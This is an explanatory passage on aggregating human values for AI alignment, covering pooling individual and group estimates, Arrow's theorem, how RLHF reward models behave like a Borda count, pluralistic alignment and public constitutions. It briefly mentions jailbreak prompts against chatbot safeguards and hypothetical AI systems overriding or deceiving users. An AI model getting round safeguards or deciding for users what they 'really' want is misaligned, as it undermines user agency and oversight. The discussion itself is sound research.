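Here n is the number of times Maria has answered, and w is the weight her answers get. With one answer, w is 63 ÷ 94, or 0.67. If the group averages 50 and she answers 62, the best estimate of her true score is 58. An unusually high answer is more likely to overstate a person's usual view than to understate it, so the formula moves it towards the group average. As she answers more often, her fluctuations cancel out and the group average gets less weight. With five answers, w is 0.91. The remaining error is 63 × (1 − w).

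| Estimate | Used for | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 1,000 people | The group | 0.1 |
| Average of 1,000 people | Maria | 63 |
| One answer from Maria | Maria | 31 |
| One answer combined with the average | Maria | 21 |
| Five answers combined with the average | Maria | 6 |

Maria would have to answer more than 300 times for her score to be as precise as the group's, and her answers would have to vary independently. Five answers given in one afternoon are probably all affected by the same mood. Some people's answers also vary more than others', as Keswani and colleagues found with choices between kidney patients. For someone whose answers vary twice as much as usual, a single answer should get a weight of only about 0.5.

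The group's advantage depends on random sampling. If people who reply to surveys care more about politics than people who don't, a larger survey will have the same error. An average may also describe nobody. If half the population scores 42 and half scores 58, the average is 50 even though no one scores 50, and the variance is about the same as in the example.

How well the group average fits individuals depends on the question. Suppose people hardly differ on some value, and the variance between them is 5 instead of 63. The group average is then off by 5 for Maria, while a single answer from her is off by 31. She would have to answer seven times before the average of her own answers was more accurate than the group's. So for values that nearly everyone shares, a group model can also be the better model of an individual.

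### Combining people who disagree

An average is only one way to combine people's views, and it doesn't work when they rank options instead of scoring them. Suppose developers ask people how a chatbot should respond when a user asks whether abortion is wrong. It could decline to discuss the subject (A), set out the main arguments (B) or give an opinion (C). Sixty percent of people rank these A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

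Under majority rule A wins, because 60 percent prefer it to each alternative. A Borda count instead gives an option one point for every option a person ranks below it. With 100 people, the points are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people who rank A, B, C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 people who rank B, C, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B, which nobody ranks last, wins the Borda count, while majority rule gives most people their first choice. Both results are defensible, and more data about people's rankings would not show which is right.

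But under the Borda count, whether A or B wins depends on whether C is on the list, even though nobody ranks C first. If the developers drop C, A beats B by 60 points to 40.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every rule of this kind has some such defect. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

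- It produces a consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, as the example shows. Majority votes between pairs of options break the first, because the group's preferences can form a cycle. If three people rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

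Arrow's theorem forces developers to give up one of its conditions, but it doesn't make group values meaningless. They can avoid the theorem by asking people to rate options instead of ranking them, and then averaging the ratings. That works only if ratings mean the same thing to different people, and Maria's 8 out of 10 may express a stronger feeling than her neighbour's 8.

### The rule inside standard training

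Developers who never choose a rule still use one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots on people's judgements, raters compare pairs of answers. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score u, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b = e^u(a) ÷ (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

This formula assumes that all raters share one set of scores, plus some noise. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters' scores differ, a reward model trained on enough data, with pairs of answers sampled evenly, ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others. This is the same order as a Borda count. In the abortion example, B beats A with 40 percent of raters and C with all of them, for an average of 70 percent. A averages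 60 percent and C 20 percent, so training favours B.

The result depends on how developers collect the feedback. If nearly all the comparisons were between A and B, the reward model would favour A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that this training follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

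Both rules ignore how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so it learns to mention the grant less. If reading about the grant lowered satisfaction by 1 point for 80 percent of users and raised it by 10 points for the rest, mentioning it would raise average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but users would prefer the answer without it in 80 percent of comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that this kind of training can erase rare but important preferences.

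*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares how much satisfaction people can lose under standard training and under Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that holds up in head-to-head comparisons with any rival. When people's choices closely follow their preferences, the worst-case loss from standard training is at least about twice as large as that from Nash learning. These worst cases don't show how much ordinary users lose.

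Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who want A pretend to rank the options A, C, B, the Borda totals become 120 for A, 80 for B and 100 for C, and A wins. Someone who trains only her own assistant has no such reason to misreport her preferences.

One partial remedy is to record the disagreement, as Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, by estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tried this on data from two sets of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without any information about which criterion each rater had used. Penalising answers with a wide range of scores also made the reward model less likely to favour harmful replies to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. But a wide range shows only that raters disagree, and someone still has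 to decide what the chatbot should do about it.

An individual's value model also needs a rule for combining conflicting answers. The theorem covers anything that influences choices without appearing in the data, including a person's mood. If Maria ranks the options A, B, C on 60 percent of days and B, C, A on the rest, a model trained only on her choices will rank B first. Pettigrew's weights for past, present and future selves address the same kind of conflict. But Maria can look at the result and say which ranking she endorses, whereas a group would need another procedure to do so, with its own rule for combining answers.

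### Keeping the model up to date

A change is easier to detect in a group than in a person. If the developer repeated the survey of 1,000 people five years later, with the variances used above, chance would rarely make the two averages differ by more than 0.9 points. If Maria gave five answers each time, chance could make her two averages differ by as much as 7 points. The developer could be confident that she had changed only if the difference were larger than that, and 7 points is nearly the typical distance between a person and the group average.

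An up-to-date group average can still hide changes in its members, however, as it did with Anna, Bram and Carla's concern for security.

Developers might also try to update a group model in advance. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model, General Social Survey results up to 2010 and asked it to predict those for 2024. The 16 items covered subjects such as abortion, marijuana, trust and the death penalty. The model's predictions were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change.

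Ghenis reports that the model got the direction of change right for 15 of 16 items, or 94 percent. But his item-by-item results mark two as wrong, including the share of people who call themselves liberal, which was 29 percent in both years. Thirteen of the 16 items rose, so always predicting a rise would have been right 81 percent of the time. The model's training data also ran to September 2021, so it may have included results from surveys after 2010.

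A stricter test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended before the 2024 survey began. It predicted that 69 percent of Americans would call same-sex relations "not wrong at all", with a range of 66 to 72 percent. The actual figure was 55 percent. Acceptance had fallen since 2021, but the model had extended the earlier rise. GPT-4o was also too confident across a set of 17 items, where its 80 percent ranges contained the 2024 result only 59 percent of the time.

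Newer models may forecast better, but reversals are hard to predict from a record that contains almost none. A developer who relied on GPT-4o's forecast would have overstated acceptance by 14 points, an error that a new survey would have avoided. Ghenis adds that even an accurate forecast wouldn't give anyone the authority to act on it. The fact that most people will probably approve of something in 2050 doesn't mean an AI system should impose it on people who oppose it today.

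For a group, acting on a change in values can be harder than detecting it. Maria can correct her assistant in one sentence, but a company or a public body has to decide whether to change a model that millions of people share, and people who preferred the old version may object.

### Between one person and everyone

A developer can also divide people into clusters with similar values. Suppose that differences between clusters account for 21 of the 63 points of variance between people. Predicting Maria's values from her cluster's average would give an error of 42, compared with 63 without clusters. With one answer from her, the error would be 18 instead of 21, and with five answers it would be 5.4 instead of 5.6. Clusters are therefore most useful for new users, about whom an assistant knows almost nothing.

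Smaller clusters fit their members better but leave fewer people in each to estimate from. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, suggest using partial pooling, the technique that combined Maria's answers with the average, to steady the estimates for small groups. They also warn that a cluster can predict choices well without corresponding to a real community or a stable value. Developers should test the model on questions where groups agree, because differences it produces there are stereotypes.

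Clusters are one tool of pluralistic alignment, which tries to represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three goals. Suppose half of a city's residents want many more car-free streets, 30 percent want some with exemptions, and 20 percent want no change.

- **Overton pluralism** means covering the range of views that people hold, so a chatbot would describe all three.
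- **Steerable pluralism** means following a chosen perspective faithfully, such as that of someone who can't walk far.
- **Distributional pluralism** means matching how common each view is, so the chatbot would give the three answers 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time.

A model can match a whole population while getting every group in it wrong. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group choose option A. A model that predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second is wrong about both, but still predicts the overall 50 percent exactly.

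Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026. Only 29 stated both a pluralistic goal and a real population to measure it against. None of the 29 tested whether a system covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

Researchers have many ways to adapt a system to a group, but less evidence that the adapted system represents the group faithfully. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that adjust a model to a user or group from a few examples, and a dataset that simulates 1,500 users. Researchers can use simulated users to test whether a system responds to different instructions, but not to measure how many real people hold each view.

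### Principles drafted by the public

Another approach is to ask people which principles a system should follow. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a "constitution", a document that developers use to train a model. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that the sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own.

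*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer. Public drafting therefore needn't make a model less capable, but showing that the model represented Americans' values more accurately would require comparing its answers with theirs.

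For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the company's existing public description of intended model behavior. The participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't. Reacting to a finished document is easier than drafting one, but a company that writes the draft decides which questions come up.

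*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a more basic objection to public drafting. A principle that enters the constitution because most participants chose it also governs how the model treats those who voted against it. Public drafting improves the process, but developers still need a rule for combining people's views.

Hostile participants are another risk. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens and a committee repeatedly revise a national AI constitution. In its tests, the text stayed stable even when half the citizens were malevolent, as long as well-intentioned people held 75 percent of the committee's seats. The safeguard therefore depends on how a country chooses the committee. Stability here means resistance to sabotage, and a good procedure should still let the text change when citizens' values do.

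Anthropic's current constitution relies on the company's own judgement. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as the company's vision for the values and behaviour of its model, Claude. A single author can explain its reasons and resolve contradictions, which is hard to do with principles from 1,000 people. But the document describes one company's values, however carefully that company considers everyone else.

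### Shared limits and individual instructions

One argument for having an AI system follow the group when it differs from the individual is that many decisions affect more than one person. For example, only one patient can receive a particular kidney, and even a perfect model of Maria's values would not show why hers should outweigh her neighbour's. A group model also needs no detailed record of her private life. And if an assistant gradually shifted her values, a model built from thousands of people would hardly change.

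Someone who favours individual models can reply that many decisions mainly affect the person who makes them. If most of Maria's compatriots care little about religion, that is no reason for her assistant to discourage her from going to church. A group model would give her worse advice and, if she followed it, make her more like everyone else. She can also refuse or correct a model of her own values, but has little say over a group average.

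These arguments apply to different decisions, so a system can use both levels. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, is a prominent example. It is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

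If Maria asks for advice from a traditional Catholic point of view, the model can give it. If she asks a contested question without choosing a perspective, the model should answer objectively instead of guessing what she would like to hear. It therefore needs a less detailed model of Maria, because she can state her values when they are relevant.

The Spec also covers conflicts between what people want now and what they might want later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that she may regret it and help her think again, but it should not treat its prediction of her later view as her decision. This limits the harm from a mistaken value model, since the user can reject the prediction before the model acts on it.

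The arrangement has weaknesses. OpenAI, not its users, sets the boundaries, although it has asked the public for comments. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases, where group and individual values conflict. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Agreed norms instead of preferences

Some researchers think AI should be aligned with neither individual nor group preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences represent human values poorly and that theories of rational choice don't show which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on those standards.

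Human professions work partly like this. Professional norms require the lawyer who draws up Maria's will to follow her instructions, keep them confidential, warn her of legal problems and refuse to help her commit fraud. He doesn't need to share her love of tradition or know how most people divide their property. Clients who disagree about almost everything else can accept those norms.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) supports the same idea and notes that training on human feedback already partly works this way. Raters usually judge answers by criteria such as helpfulness, which describe a good assistant rather than what each rater personally wants. On this view, preferences still provide information, much as a client's wishes do for a lawyer.

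Agreed norms can also ease the problem that Arrow identified. His theorem applies to rules that must produce a full ranking of the options from any possible set of individual rankings. A negotiated standard can cover only what people agree on and leave the rest to individual users. For example, it might prohibit an assistant from deceiving anyone but leave open whether security matters more than freedom.

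Even with negotiation, someone still has to decide whose consent counts and what happens if some people refuse. People may also agree on a norm but apply it differently, as they did when Hanel and colleagues asked for examples of equality. An assistant that must "respect the user's autonomy" could either help a user take a dangerous risk or try to talk her out of it.

Role norms also change. Doctors once commonly hid cancer diagnoses from patients to spare them distress, but many now consider it a duty to disclose them. An AI system trained on the older norm would have deceived patients who, by later standards, had a right to the truth.

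Following a norm can also require knowledge of the individual. If a group agrees that an assistant should help people pursue the goals they endorse on reflection, the assistant still has to find out which of her goals Maria endorses in this way.
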